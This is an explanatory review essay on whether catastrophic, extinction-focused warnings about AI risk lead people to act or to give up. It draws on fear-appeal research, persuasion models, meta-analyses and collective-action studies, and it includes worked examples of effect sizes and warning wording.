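# Do catastrophic framings of AI risk produce action or fatalism?

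## What counts as a catastrophic framing, as action and as fatalism

Some of the people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) believe that future systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world. Many of them say so in public, and they disagree with their critics and with each other about whether this helps. Some argue that people do not act on a danger they have not heard about, while others argue that people who hear they are doomed stop trying. Both claims are more about human psychology than about machines, and psychologists have studied frightening messages since at least the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns.

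A catastrophic framing presents AI risk mainly as a threat of human extinction, permanent loss of control or mass death. A government report that mentions extinction once, after job losses, fraud and biased hiring software, does not qualify.

The best-known example is the one-sentence statement in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (May 30, 2023): "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) states its whole thesis in its title, where "it" means artificial superintelligence, or AI much smarter than any human.

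These two examples differ more than they seem to. The 2023 sentence gives no probability and names no culprit. The book title presents death as nearly certain, but only if someone builds the AI. Read literally, neither says that humanity is doomed, though a hurried reader could easily think so.

Not every catastrophic framing is a fear appeal, either. A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to persuade people to act on it. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, Witte (1995) says a typical fear appeal has two parts. The first raises perceived threat, which combines how severe people think a danger is with how likely they think it is to reach them. The second explains what they should do and why it would work. Witte notes that risk messages often lack the second part, and suspects that this is a key reason people react badly to them. An ordinary reader of the 2023 sentence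 learns that something should be a priority, but not what to do about it.

### The case for each side

Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* reported that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". That is partly a moral argument, and it would stand even if the warning moved nobody. The statement also had a practical aim. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), its preamble noted that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and said the purpose was to open up discussion.

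Radon gas is a good test of the practical argument. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Surgeon General's office announced that 80 million households should test their homes for radon, which causes lung cancer. Tests were simple and cheap, and a household that found radon could fix the problem fairly easily, but hardly anyone responded. Witte's explanation is that people did not feel threatened, because they assumed their own homes had less radon than average and underestimated how serious it was. The example supports those who want to speak bluntly, but it also shows that telling people about a danger is not always enough to make them feel threatened. The defensible version of the claim is therefore that people do not act on a danger that seems remote or minor to them, and that plain talk of death is one way to make it seem close and serious.

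Witte's work also supports the opposing case. In Witte's model of persuasion, people who feel moderately able to cope with a threat respond well as it grows, up to a point. If the threat keeps growing but they feel no more able to cope, it comes to seem insurmountable, and they turn from managing the danger to managing their fear. Extinction is about as large as a threat can get, so on this view an advocate who raises the stakes without also raising people's sense that they can do something pushes them past the point where they respond well.

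The two positions are compatible, because someone can need to feel a threat before acting and still give up when the threat looks hopeless. In practice, the camps are divided by an empirical question about efficacy, the belief that an action would work and that one can take it.

Response efficacy is the belief that a recommended action would reduce the danger. Self-efficacy is the belief that one is able to carry the action out. A person can easily hold one belief without the other. In *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, Foster (2026) describes a video in which the historian Rutger Bregman tells viewers to panic about AI, then asks them to call their representatives, protest, donate to AI safety organisations and talk to other people. Foster found this "a ludicrous ending". Foster plainly knows how to make the call but finds it absurdly small compared with the end of the world, so the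 missing belief is response efficacy, not self-efficacy. Foster then brings up the anarchists who took up arms in the Spanish Civil War, so the complaint is that the proposed action is too weak, not that no action would help.

Collective efficacy is the belief that a group acting together can reduce the danger. Devlin (2026) appeals to it directly in *Down with AI doom*. In a UK survey by the King's College London institute that Devlin leads, 70% of respondents thought it would be difficult or impossible for them to avoid AI. Devlin responds to that powerlessness with "we have the numbers", citing lawsuits over copyright, marches against data centres, and tens of thousands of letters to members of parliament. The essay is about the spread of AI in daily life, not extinction, but the distinction between individual and collective efficacy applies to both. One person acting alone can do almost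 nothing to prevent an AI catastrophe, so collective efficacy probably matters more here than it does for sunscreen or smoking.

### Four responses to a warning

Protective action means doing something intended to reduce the danger, such as getting a test or a vaccination in response to a health campaign. With AI, it is nearly always political or professional, such as joining a protest, donating or changing careers. Witte uses a broader category, "message acceptance", which also includes changes in attitude and intention, so a person can accept a message without acting on it.

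Defensive avoidance is dealing with fear by not thinking about the danger or not taking in information about it. Witte gives the example of a person who decides not to think about skin cancer because it is too scary. Oliver (2026), in *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, sees the same thing across London, where people read books and go about their day as if the threat did not exist. Oliver may be right, but these people may also have never heard the warning, or have heard it and not believed it.

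Disbelief belongs to a separate response, rejection of the message, in which a person concludes that the warning is false, inflated or manipulative. Messer (2026), for example, writes in *The death of humanity* that the predicted end "is not coming" and that everyone telling the story "is selling you something". Some rejection is reactance, which is resistance to a message because it feels like pressure or manipulation. Some is ordinary disagreement, since someone who has weighed the arguments for expecting extinction and found them weak is not necessarily defending against fear, and may never have felt any.

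Researchers have divided these responses differently. Witte groups avoidance, denial and reactance together as rejection. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes a 1953 scheme in which Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach separated inattention and avoidance from aggression towards the communicator, though they counted playing down the threat as avoidance. For AI, separating avoidance from rejection is useful because an advocate would need to respond to each differently. A softer tone might regain the attention of someone who avoids the subject, but it would do little to persuade someone who thinks the premise is wrong.

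Fatalism is the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. It doesn't require avoiding the subject or rejecting the warning. A fatalist may read about AI every day, and a fatalist about extinction accepts the warning completely.

Avoidance, rejection and fatalism all look like inaction from the outside. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask people whether they think the danger is real, whether they avoid the subject, and whether they think anything could change the outcome. A researcher who only counts signatures on a petition can't tell which of the three kept people from signing.

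### Why pessimism is not fatalism

Pessimism is the belief that a bad outcome is likely, while fatalism is the belief that action won't change how likely it is. Suppose p is the chance of catastrophe if nobody acts, and q is the chance if people do what the advocates ask. A pessimist has a high p, and a fatalist thinks q equals p. Someone who puts p at 95% and q at 60% is very pessimistic but has a strong reason to act. Someone who puts both at 10% is a fatalist even though they expect things to turn out fine.

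Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimists of the first sort. They write, "The default outcome is lethal, but the situation is not hopeless." Their reason is that superintelligence does not exist yet and people can still prevent its creation. Torres, a critic of AI doomerism who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, also lists the probability of extinction and its inevitability as separate questions in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (2026).

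A person may think that their own phone call would change nothing but that a million phone calls would change a great deal. This person has low response efficacy for their own act and high collective efficacy. They are not a fatalist, but they would be recorded as one in a survey whose only question is "can you do anything about this?"

Fatalism also has sources other than catastrophic warnings. Devlin blames technological determinism, the idea that technology arrives and society adapts, for making choices look inevitable. People can pick up this idea from cheerful advertising as easily as from talk of extinction. So finding fatalists among people who have heard catastrophic warnings does not show that the warnings made them fatalistic.

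### The ladder of outcomes

Researchers who study warnings measure different things, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating them as one. It helps to picture a ladder with four rungs:

1. Risk perception: how likely and how severe a person judges the danger to be.
2. Policy support: whether the person favours a law, a treaty or a pause in development.
3. Stated intention: what the person says they will do.
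4. Observed behaviour: what somebody records the person doing.

Fear may or may not move a person up the ladder, so it is not counted as a step on it. Experimenters can produce fear fairly reliably. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, found that road-safety messages had a large effect on how frightened people reported feeling.

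A result for one stage does not carry over to the next, because each stage depends on things that the previous one does not. For example, risk perception does not always lead to support for a policy such as a pause. Oliver describes industry leaders who accept that the threat is real and whose high risk perception leads them to argue for racing ahead instead, because China might get there first. Intention, in turn, requires more than policy support, because campaigning for a treaty takes effort and favouring one does not.

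Psychologists have measured how often people fail to act on their intentions. Prestwich and colleagues (2015) cite a review of exercise, condom use and cancer screening in which a median of 47% of the people who intended to act did not. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, describe how people miss a brief opportunity, neglect a preparatory step, or forget. In one experiment they cite, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot an intended act after a five-second delay, and 24% did when something divided their attention.

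Correlations make the gap between intention and behaviour look smaller than it is. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, combined earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool other studies' results) and found a correlation of 0.42 between intention and later behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation fell to 0.22 once they accounted for past behaviour. Some of the apparent effect of intentions is therefore habit, since people who already exercise tend to intend to exercise.

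Few studies of frightening messages measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles and reports generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one of the 54 measured behaviour. In that study, tetanus vaccination did not differ between people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal and people who saw one without.

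The ladder is for sorting results, and people can skip steps. In the review that Prestwich and colleagues cite, 7% of those who did not intend to act did so anyway. These figures come from health research, and the 47% may not apply to AI. Sheeran and Webb note that people are more likely to follow through on easy things, and a single call to a legislator is easier than a year of exercise.

### Reading an effect size

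To compare studies that used different questionnaires, researchers convert their results to a common unit. Effect size d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations, where the standard deviation is a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

d = (average of those who saw the message − average of those who did not) ÷ standard deviation

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples totaling 27,372 people and found that fear appeals had an average effect size of d = 0.29. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20, that would be a difference of about six points.

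This effect is easier to understand as the chance that a random person who saw the message scores higher than a random person who did not. *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic* (Wuensch, 2015) calculates that chance by dividing d by the square root of 2 and looking up the result on the normal curve. Here 0.29 ÷ 1.414 is about 0.205, which corresponds to 58%, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. By the usual convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, and a d of 0.5 corresponds to 64%. A randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman about 92% of the time, which is a d of 2.

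The 58% describes how far two overlapping groups have shifted relative to each other. It does not mean that the message persuaded 58% of people, or even 8%. The conversion assumes that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a similar spread, and Ruscio and Gera (2013) warn that d itself is sensitive to outliers and to departures from these assumptions.

The average effect of 0.29 combines attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so it doesn't isolate the effect on behaviour. When Sheeran and Webb looked at experiments that produced a medium-to-large change in intentions, the resulting change in behaviour was only d = 0.36. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) reports that such messages prompt both protective and defensive responses, so a minority of the audience could give up even when the average effect is positive.

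### What each kind of evidence can show

An experiment that randomly assigns people to see a message or not can show that the message caused a difference, at least for those people on that day. A meta-analysis pools many such experiments for a steadier estimate, but it is limited to what they measured. Only 71 of the 248 studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled measured fear directly, so the pooled result is more about the effects of frightening messages than the effects of feeling afraid.

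Surveys taken before and after an event provide weaker evidence than they appear to. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard talk that Soares gave on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Agreement with the 2023 statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, which the survey quoted word for word, rose from 93% to 96%, but it had almost no room to rise further. These people had chosen to attend a talk with that title, there was no comparison group, and some may have felt pressure to give the answer the speaker had just argued for. The survey measured belief but only part of support for policy, since a person can call something a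 global priority without favouring any particular law, and nobody checked what the audience did afterwards.

Opinion polls of representative samples can show how common a belief is and which beliefs go together, but not which belief caused the other. If people who fear AI are also more active, the fear may have led to the activism or resulted from it. Records of protests, donations and legislation capture real behaviour, but many things happen at once, and a bill that follows a famous warning may owe more to a scandal in the same month. Personal accounts can establish that a response exists and describe what it feels like, but they cannot show how common it is. Because writing one takes some effort, the people who have given up most completely are probably missing from them.

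## How theories of persuasion say a frightening message works

The claim that extinction warnings make people give up rests largely on Witte's model of persuasion. That model came out of about forty years of attempts to explain why frightening messages sometimes work and sometimes don't. *Threat, efficacy, and the ambivalent role of COVID-19 news*, published in 2026, still calls it the predominant framework for predicting protective behaviour. The older models remain useful because their predictions about the effect of a warning that offers no remedy differ from those of Witte's model and from each other.

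### Too much fear

The idea that too much fear backfires goes back to an experiment by Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach, which Allen (1953) summarises in *Attitude and Opinion Change*. They divided 200 Connecticut high-school students into a control group and three groups that heard different versions of a 15-minute talk on brushing teeth. All three versions gave the same facts about tooth decay and the same advice. The strong version dwelt on pain, disease and bodily damage, the moderate version described the same dangers more factually, and the minimal version rarely mentioned them.

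A week later, the students who had heard the minimal version had followed the advice most. The strong version produced no significant change in dental habits. The students who heard it had learned the facts as well as everyone else and rated the talk as more interesting, but they also disliked it most. Janis and Feshbach argued that advice about brushing did not fully relieve the fear the talk had aroused, so the students were motivated to ignore the danger or play it down.

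*Threat, Fear, and Persuasion* (Shen and Dillard, 2014) describes the drive model, in which fear works like hunger or thirst and people adopt whatever relieves it. If the recommended action relieves their fear, they take that action. If it doesn't, they deny the danger or avoid the message. In this model the problem is unrelieved fear, which is not quite the same as strong fear.

Janis later proposed that persuasion rises with fear and then falls. Boster and Mongeau (1984) explain in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages* that people who feel little fear reassure themselves and carry on, those who feel a moderate amount look for sensible precautions, and those who feel a great deal become preoccupied and defensive. In 1970, Kenneth Higbee derived the same curve from a different idea, proposing that as a message becomes more frightening, people judge the harm to be worse but less likely. If Higbee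 was right, extinction may sound too terrible to be true, and people would typically respond with disbelief rather than despair.

The curve is hard to refute because Janis held that its peak moves with the message, the situation and the person. A defender can therefore explain almost any result by placing the audience on one side of the peak or the other. Tannenbaum and colleagues add that a fair test needs at least three levels of fear within one study, because one researcher may call a message moderate that another would call mild.

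### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

In 1970 Howard Leventhal proposed that a frightening message starts two processes: danger control, in which people look for ways to avert the threat, and fear control, in which they try to feel less afraid. Someone who finds a lump can book a scan, which deals with the danger, or have a drink and go to bed, which deals with the fear.

The distinction has lasted, but Leventhal never specified how the two processes interact or what triggers each one. He expected more fear to bring more persuasion in most cases. Other researchers used the same model to predict that persuasion rises and then falls as fear increases, and Shen and Dillard read it as predicting that the most frightened people will be the least persuaded. Boster and Mongeau conclude that the model is unfalsifiable because it allows every possible result and gives no way to predict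 which one will occur.

Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory, from 1975, was more precise. It moved the emphasis from fear to three judgements, which combine by multiplication:

protection motivation = severity of the harm × probability of the harm if nothing changes × effectiveness of the response

Suppose a person judges the severity of a harm at 0.9, its probability at 0.5 and the effectiveness of the response at 0.8, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The person's motivation is their product, 0.36. If the person thinks the response is useless, the motivation is zero, however severe the harm.

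A 1983 revision of protection motivation theory added self-efficacy. *Protection motivation theory and health behaviour* (Balla and Hagger, 2024) describes the current version, in which people also weigh the drawbacks of protecting themselves and the rewards of carrying on as before. Those rewards are considerable with AI, since many people who hear the warning use the technology every day.

Balla and Hagger treat protection motivation as equivalent to intention, so a successful test of the theory may only show an effect on intention, the third rung of the ladder. The theory also allows for avoidance and denial, called maladaptive coping, but Balla and Hagger note that few studies measure these responses.

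### Witte's model, step by step

*Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (Witte, 1992) introduced the extended parallel process model to explain why fear appeals fail. Witte kept Leventhal's two processes and used Rogers's judgements to predict which one would dominate.

A person first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they go no further and the message has no effect. If it seems serious, they are motivated to judge efficacy, which means whether the recommended action works and whether they can do it. When the message doesn't address efficacy, people rely on past experience and existing beliefs.

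The person then weighs efficacy against threat, perhaps without noticing. As long as efficacy is greater, danger control dominates, and a bigger threat produces more motivation to act. At the critical point, where threat begins to outweigh efficacy, fear control takes over, and the person avoids the subject, dismisses the message as overblown or resents it as manipulation. Witte's summary is that threat determines how strong the response is, and efficacy determines whether it is danger control or fear control.

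So the same message can have opposite effects on two people, because someone with high efficacy never reaches the critical point, while someone who sees no effective response reaches it at once.

*Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* explains that Rogers's protection motivation theory predicts the most change when threat and efficacy are both high, and that Witte's model adds a separate defensive motivation that leads people to reject the message. A warning with no remedy has no effect in Rogers's 1975 formula, but it can do harm in Witte's model.

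In practice, this means finding out what an audience already believes. People who are already frightened need to hear about the remedy, and more detail about the threat will only make things worse. Witte cites a poll taken near two French nuclear power stations after the Chernobyl accident, when European governments were assuring people that their own reactors were safe. Only 11% of respondents wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened.

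### Where is the critical point?

In 1995 Witte proposed a formula for telling which process dominates:

discriminating value = standardised efficacy − standardised threat

A positive value predicts danger control and a negative one predicts fear control. Standardising a score means expressing it as the number of standard deviations it is above or below the group's average.

Witte tested this on 40 students who had read a message about preventing AIDS. Those with positive values had more favourable attitudes towards condoms than those with negative values, but the difference in intentions to use condoms was not statistically significant. Witte described the results as preliminary.

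The formula's deeper problem is that it can rank people within a group but can't show how much threat is too much. Standardised scores always average zero, so the discriminating value does too, and unless the scores are very lopsided, about half of any group will fall on each side of zero. Witte's two studies split 20 to 19 and 78 to 67. A group of terrified people would divide in much the same way as a group of calm ones. Witte accepts that the critical point probably varies with the topic, the population and the individual. That leaves the model open to the same complaint as Janis's curve, because a researcher can always say after a failed message that threat must have exceeded efficacy.

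The evidence for the rest of the model is not much stronger. By 2012, researchers had found unequivocal support for none of its 12 formal propositions and had never explicitly tested a few of them. They had also measured its concepts inconsistently, and the model includes little about timing.

Its central prediction is that threat and efficacy interact, so the effect of raising the threat should depend on how much efficacy people feel. If the two instead helped separately, a frightening message would do some good even without a remedy, and more good with one. Shen and Dillard report that the meta-analyses available to them showed separate effects and no evidence of the interaction. However, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, which Witte co-wrote, found the strongest defensive responses where fear was high and efficacy low.

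A proper test of these theories would vary threat and efficacy independently, assign people at random and record what they did. According to *Fear the Flu, Not the Flu Shot*, as few as six studies had done all of this in nearly 70 years of research.

Shen and Dillard raise a different objection, which I think deserves more attention than it gets.

The models describe how one person's fear rises and then subsides over a few minutes, but nearly all the experiments measure fear once and compare different people. A finding that more frightened people were more persuaded therefore does not test whether relief from fear persuades people.

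To test that, Shen and Dillard reanalysed an experiment in which students read about the dangers of influenza and then about a free vaccination. The students had reported their fear before the message, after the threat and again after the recommendation. A rise in fear followed by a fall predicted a more favourable attitude to vaccination, consistent with the drive model. But peak fear also predicted a change in intention, independently of the later fall. The rise and fall predicted attitudes only among students with a high fear of needles. This is one dataset about one vaccine, but it suggests that how frightened people are at the end of a message may matter as well as how frightened they get during it.

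### Reminders of death

Terror management theory starts from mortality rather than persuasion. Pyszczynski, Lockett and colleagues (2021), who include the theory's originators, argue in *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic* that knowing we will die creates a constant potential for terror. People keep this terror in check with a cultural worldview, self-esteem and close relationships. A worldview can offer literal immortality, such as heaven, or symbolic immortality through something that outlasts the individual, such as a family or a nation.

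The theory distinguishes two sets of defences. While people are consciously thinking about death, they use proximal defences, which deal with the threat itself. They may suppress the thought, deny that they are vulnerable or take up healthier habits. Once the thought is only at the edge of awareness, they use distal defences, which have no logical connection to the threat. They become more attached to their worldview and try harder to live up to it.

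If this is right, a warning about extinction could later make conservatives more conservative and liberals more liberal. It could also produce activism. Pyszczynski and colleagues suggest that the deaths in the pandemic probably intensified the protests after the police killing of George Floyd, because protesting made people feel they were doing something of value. They did not test this interpretation. The theory can explain denial, hand-washing, polarisation and protest, but it is not much help in predicting which of them a given warning will produce.

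Terror management theory has a poor experimental record on the point most relevant to this question. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something merely unpleasant. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, ran one such study in 22 laboratories with about 3,400 participants, using dental pain as the comparison. Participants then made words from letters or completed fragments such as "COFF _ _", which can become "coffin" or "coffee". Writing about death brought death-related words to mind, and the effect was stronger without a delay. Most terror management theorists would have expected the delay to strengthen it.

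Many Labs 4 tested whether thoughts of death make people defend their worldview, which that study did not. With more than 2,000 participants in 21 laboratories, it found an average effect of 0.07 on a scale similar to Cohen's d, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. FORRT's *Role of consciousness and accessibility of death-related thoughts in mortality salience effects*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists Many Labs 4 as a failed replication. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020) found evidence against the effect, which is a stronger result than finding no evidence for it.

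Smaller projects have also failed to replicate the effects of death reminders. Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022), in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, found no effect on patriotism in either of two experiments, and Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all*, report further failures. Supporters can still cite many positive results, but these can be fragile. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects*, pooled 64 results on whether death reminders make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds and found an effect of 0.34. After various corrections for selective publication and flexible analysis, the estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15.

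People who read about death do think about it, but there is little reliable evidence that thinking about it makes them cling to their worldview. Arguments against extinction warnings are weak if they depend on this effect.

### When the remedy is political

Nearly all of this research concerns dangers that people can reduce for themselves regardless of what others do, for example by using a condom. In contrast, calling a legislator about AI barely changes the caller's own risk.

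Suppose a treaty would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 2%, and one phone call raises the chance of getting the treaty by one in ten million. The call then reduces the caller's own risk of dying by eight in a billion, which is negligible as self-protection. But about eight billion people get the same reduction, so the call saves 64 lives on average. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same act can look pointless or extremely valuable depending on whose safety the caller considers. Rogers and Witte built their models mainly around people protecting themselves.

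The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of the free-rider problem in 1965. Members of a large group benefit from a shared good whether or not they helped to secure it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. A treaty on AI risk, for example, would also protect people who never lobbied for it.

Expecting more people to act can therefore make a person either more or less likely to join them. If success needs a million callers, one more is futile when only a hundred seem likely to call, and unnecessary when two million are already calling. In an experiment in Hong Kong, the economists Davide Cantoni, David Yang, Noam Yuchtman and Jane Zhang asked students how many others they expected at a coming protest, then told some of them what other students were planning. Those who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, whereas advocates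 who advertise the size of their movement usually assume that large numbers encourage people to join.

Research on collective action also identifies motives that the fear models leave out. When the psychologists Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears pooled studies of it in 2008, they found that people were more likely to take part if they felt a sense of injustice, believed the group could succeed and identified with the group. Only the belief in success resembles anything in Witte's model. Anger at those responsible fits the model especially badly, because Witte treats it as a way of controlling fear. In an example about people who live beside a nuclear reactor, Witte lists "angry protests" alongside denial and ignoring the reactor, but a protest might get the reactor closed. A researcher who applied Witte's categories unchanged to AI could count a march on a laboratory as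 evidence that a message had failed, even if the message inspired the march.

Even people who believe that their action works may find it unrewarding. Daniel Västfjäll, Paul Slovic and Marcus Mayorga named this effect pseudoinefficacy in 2015. In their experiments, people felt less good about helping children in need when they were also aware of other children they could not help, even though their help did just as much good. In the same way, someone might accept that a treaty would cut the risk from 10% to 2% and still feel defeated by the remaining 2%.

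Pseudoinefficacy is a mistake only if the action does some good. Foster found it ludicrous to answer the end of the world with a phone call. That reaction may have been pseudoinefficacy, or Foster may have judged correctly that the call would achieve very little.

### One warning in three versions

Consider a message that says only, "There is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years."

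Janis would expect avoidance if the sentence frightens people, since it offers no relief. But it may not frighten them. Shen and Dillard cite a study in which only two-thirds of public service announcements about HIV and AIDS produced any fear, and a bare percentage is less vivid than most of those. In Rogers's formula, the motivation is zero because the sentence recommends no response. In Witte's model, the outcome depends on what readers already believe they can do. A senator or an AI researcher might act, while someone with no idea how to influence AI would be more likely to avoid the subject.

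A second version adds, "An international treaty to halt the training of more powerful systems would cut that risk to 2%." In the terms used earlier for fatalism, this version puts p at 10% and q at 2%. The addition raises response efficacy, but only for action by governments. Readers now have a policy to favour, so support for the treaty should rise, but their intentions to act should change much less because they still have no part to play.

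A third version continues, "Call your representative before Thursday's vote. 30,000 people have called so far, and here is the number." This gives readers an easy step to take and some reason to think it will help. Witte's model predicts danger control, and the drive model predicts that fear will fall as they read the ending. But readers could also conclude from the 30,000 callers that other people are already dealing with the problem.

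A made-up example shows how much these predictions depend on details. Witte illustrates the formula with unstandardised ratings from 1 to 7 on four threat items and four efficacy items. Suppose a reader rates extinction 7 on both severity items and 3 on both likelihood items, for a threat total of 20.

| Version | Response efficacy | Self-efficacy | Efficacy total | Efficacy minus threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
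| Warning alone | 2 + 2 | 2 + 2 | 8 | −12 |
| With a named policy | 5 + 5 | 2 + 2 | 14 | −6 |
| With a step that others are taking | 5 + 5 | 6 + 6 | 22 | +2 |

Only the third version's result predicts action, and only by a small margin. If the reader finds 10% alarmingly high and rates the likelihood at 5 and 5, the threat total becomes 24 and the result falls to −2, which predicts avoidance. The scores in the third row also assume that the reader is judging the combined effect of all the calls. A reader who thinks only about their own call might rate its effectiveness at 2 and 2, which lowers the result to −4 even with the original threat total.

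Witte found that almost all students rated AIDS as extremely serious whichever message they had read, and had to ask them to rank ways of dying to get any variation. Most people would presumably rate extinction as extremely serious too, so a warning about AI can change how likely they think extinction is much more than how bad they think it would be.

### What later evidence can test

The models disagree on several points that experiments, polls and records of behaviour could help to settle:

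1. A warning without a remedy should make people with low efficacy less willing to act than if they had heard nothing, according to Witte. Rogers's formula predicts no change. If threat and efficacy work separately, the warning should still help a little.
2. When a study compares at least three levels of fear, Janis's curve predicts that the middle level will persuade best. The rival view is that more fear keeps producing more persuasion.
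3. Naming a policy should raise support for it more than it raises people's intention to do anything. Adding a specific step should raise intention and, if the step is easy enough, behaviour.
4. News that others are acting should increase participation if people doubt that the effort can succeed, and reduce it if they think it will succeed without them.
5. If terror management theory is right, talk of extinction should make people's existing political views more extreme, especially after a delay.
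6. If catastrophic warnings cause fatalism, people who hear them should come to see less difference between the risk if nobody acts and the risk if people do.

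## What meta-analyses of fear appeals found

By 2013 researchers had published at least eight meta-analyses of fear appeals, and more have followed. Most found that frightening messages persuade people a little, on average. Their results differ for messages that frighten people who see no good way to respond, the kind that matters most in the argument about AI. Much of the difference comes from which experiments each team chose to include.

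### Syntheses before 2015

In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, Witte and Mike Allen compared strong fear appeals with weak ones. Strong appeals gave people a greater sense of threat and persuaded them more. Strong fear combined with a high-efficacy message produced the most behaviour change.

Witte and Allen's finding that defensive responses were strongest where fear was high and efficacy low is probably the best meta-analytic evidence that warnings without a remedy make people avoid the subject, because the larger syntheses that followed pooled only attitudes, intentions and behaviour. But their analysis of how threat and efficacy combine has weaknesses. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, point out that a message could count as high in efficacy if it addressed response efficacy, self-efficacy or both. Witte and Allen also used an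 ordinary analysis of variance instead of the version designed for meta-analysis. Examined separately, the two kinds of efficacy statement had almost the same effect on behaviour, at about 0.26 for response efficacy and 0.25 for self-efficacy.

In a 2007 meta-analysis, Natascha de Hoog, Wolfgang Stroebe and John de Wit separated messages about how severe a danger is from messages about how likely it is to affect the reader. Stressing severity improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour, while stressing personal risk improved intentions and behaviour but not attitudes. They also tested whether either kind of message worked better with information about how effective the recommended response is. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 and none was statistically significant, so they fit poorly with theories in which that information is decisive.

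In 2014, Paschal Sheeran, Peter Harris and Tracy Epton analyzed a broader set of experiments, many of which were not fear appeals. These experiments tried to change how people appraise a risk by raising its perceived likelihood or severity, making people worried now, or making them expect to feel regret later. According to Bigsby and Albarracín, interventions that also raised response efficacy did better by 0.38 than those that didn't, and those that raised both kinds of efficacy did better by 0.98 than those that raised neither.

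An effect of 0.98 is very large for this field, but it comes from seven comparisons and may overstate how much raising efficacy helps. Sheeran, Harris and Epton sorted interventions by whether they raised efficacy, not by whether they were designed to. An intervention that changes one belief is probably good at changing others too, and those changes may account for part of the effect.

### The largest synthesis

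Tannenbaum and colleagues included any experiment that varied how frightening a message was and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The comparison group could see a milder message, a neutral one or nothing. They screened 430 reports and kept 127, of which 9% were unpublished. The average effect of 0.29 given earlier (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35) is based on 248 samples from these reports, with 27,372 people in total. On average, the samples had a mean age of about 23 and were two-thirds female.

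When an experiment had several groups, the team compared the group that saw the most frightening message with the one that saw the least frightening, or preferably with a group that saw no message. In comparisons with a no-message group, the frightened group also received facts and advice that the other group did not, so part of the 0.29 may come from information rather than fear.

The team then sorted the samples by what the message contained and what it asked people to do.

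| Type of message | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without an efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Stresses severity and personal risk | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
| Stresses personal risk only | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 | 20 |
| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
| Stresses neither | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 | 17 |
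| Recommends a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |

Messages with an efficacy statement had about twice the effect of messages without one, but those without one still helped. This result best fits the third of the three predictions set out earlier for a warning with no remedy, which was that threat and efficacy each do some good separately.

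Half of the samples saw a message that stressed severity alone. These messages improved attitudes and intentions, but the interval for their effect on behaviour ran from −0.08 to 0.42, so they may not have changed what people did. When a message also stressed personal risk, the interval was 0.24 to 0.63. In one experiment on breast cancer, the personal version gave the same statistic as the impersonal one and added, "You also run that risk!" An extinction warning is closer to the severity-only messages if it dwells on how terrible the end would be and gives readers no reason to expect it in their own lifetimes.

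Fear appeals may not work better for one-time actions because people have to do them only once, since nobody assigned the actions at random. Vaccination differs from lifelong exercise in how much good it does as well as in how often a person has to do it. Every comparison in the table has the same problem. The result is therefore only tentative encouragement for advocates who want people to make a single phone call.

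The effect rose by about 0.03 for every ten percentage points more women in a sample, but the subject of the messages may explain part of this difference. Some all-female samples heard about breast self-examination or breast cancer, and some all-male samples heard about dangerous driving. Taken literally, the trend implies an effect of only about 0.09 for an all-male audience, which would suggest that fear appeals have little effect on the mostly male technical staff of AI laboratories. The effect was no different for people who had already begun to change their behaviour.

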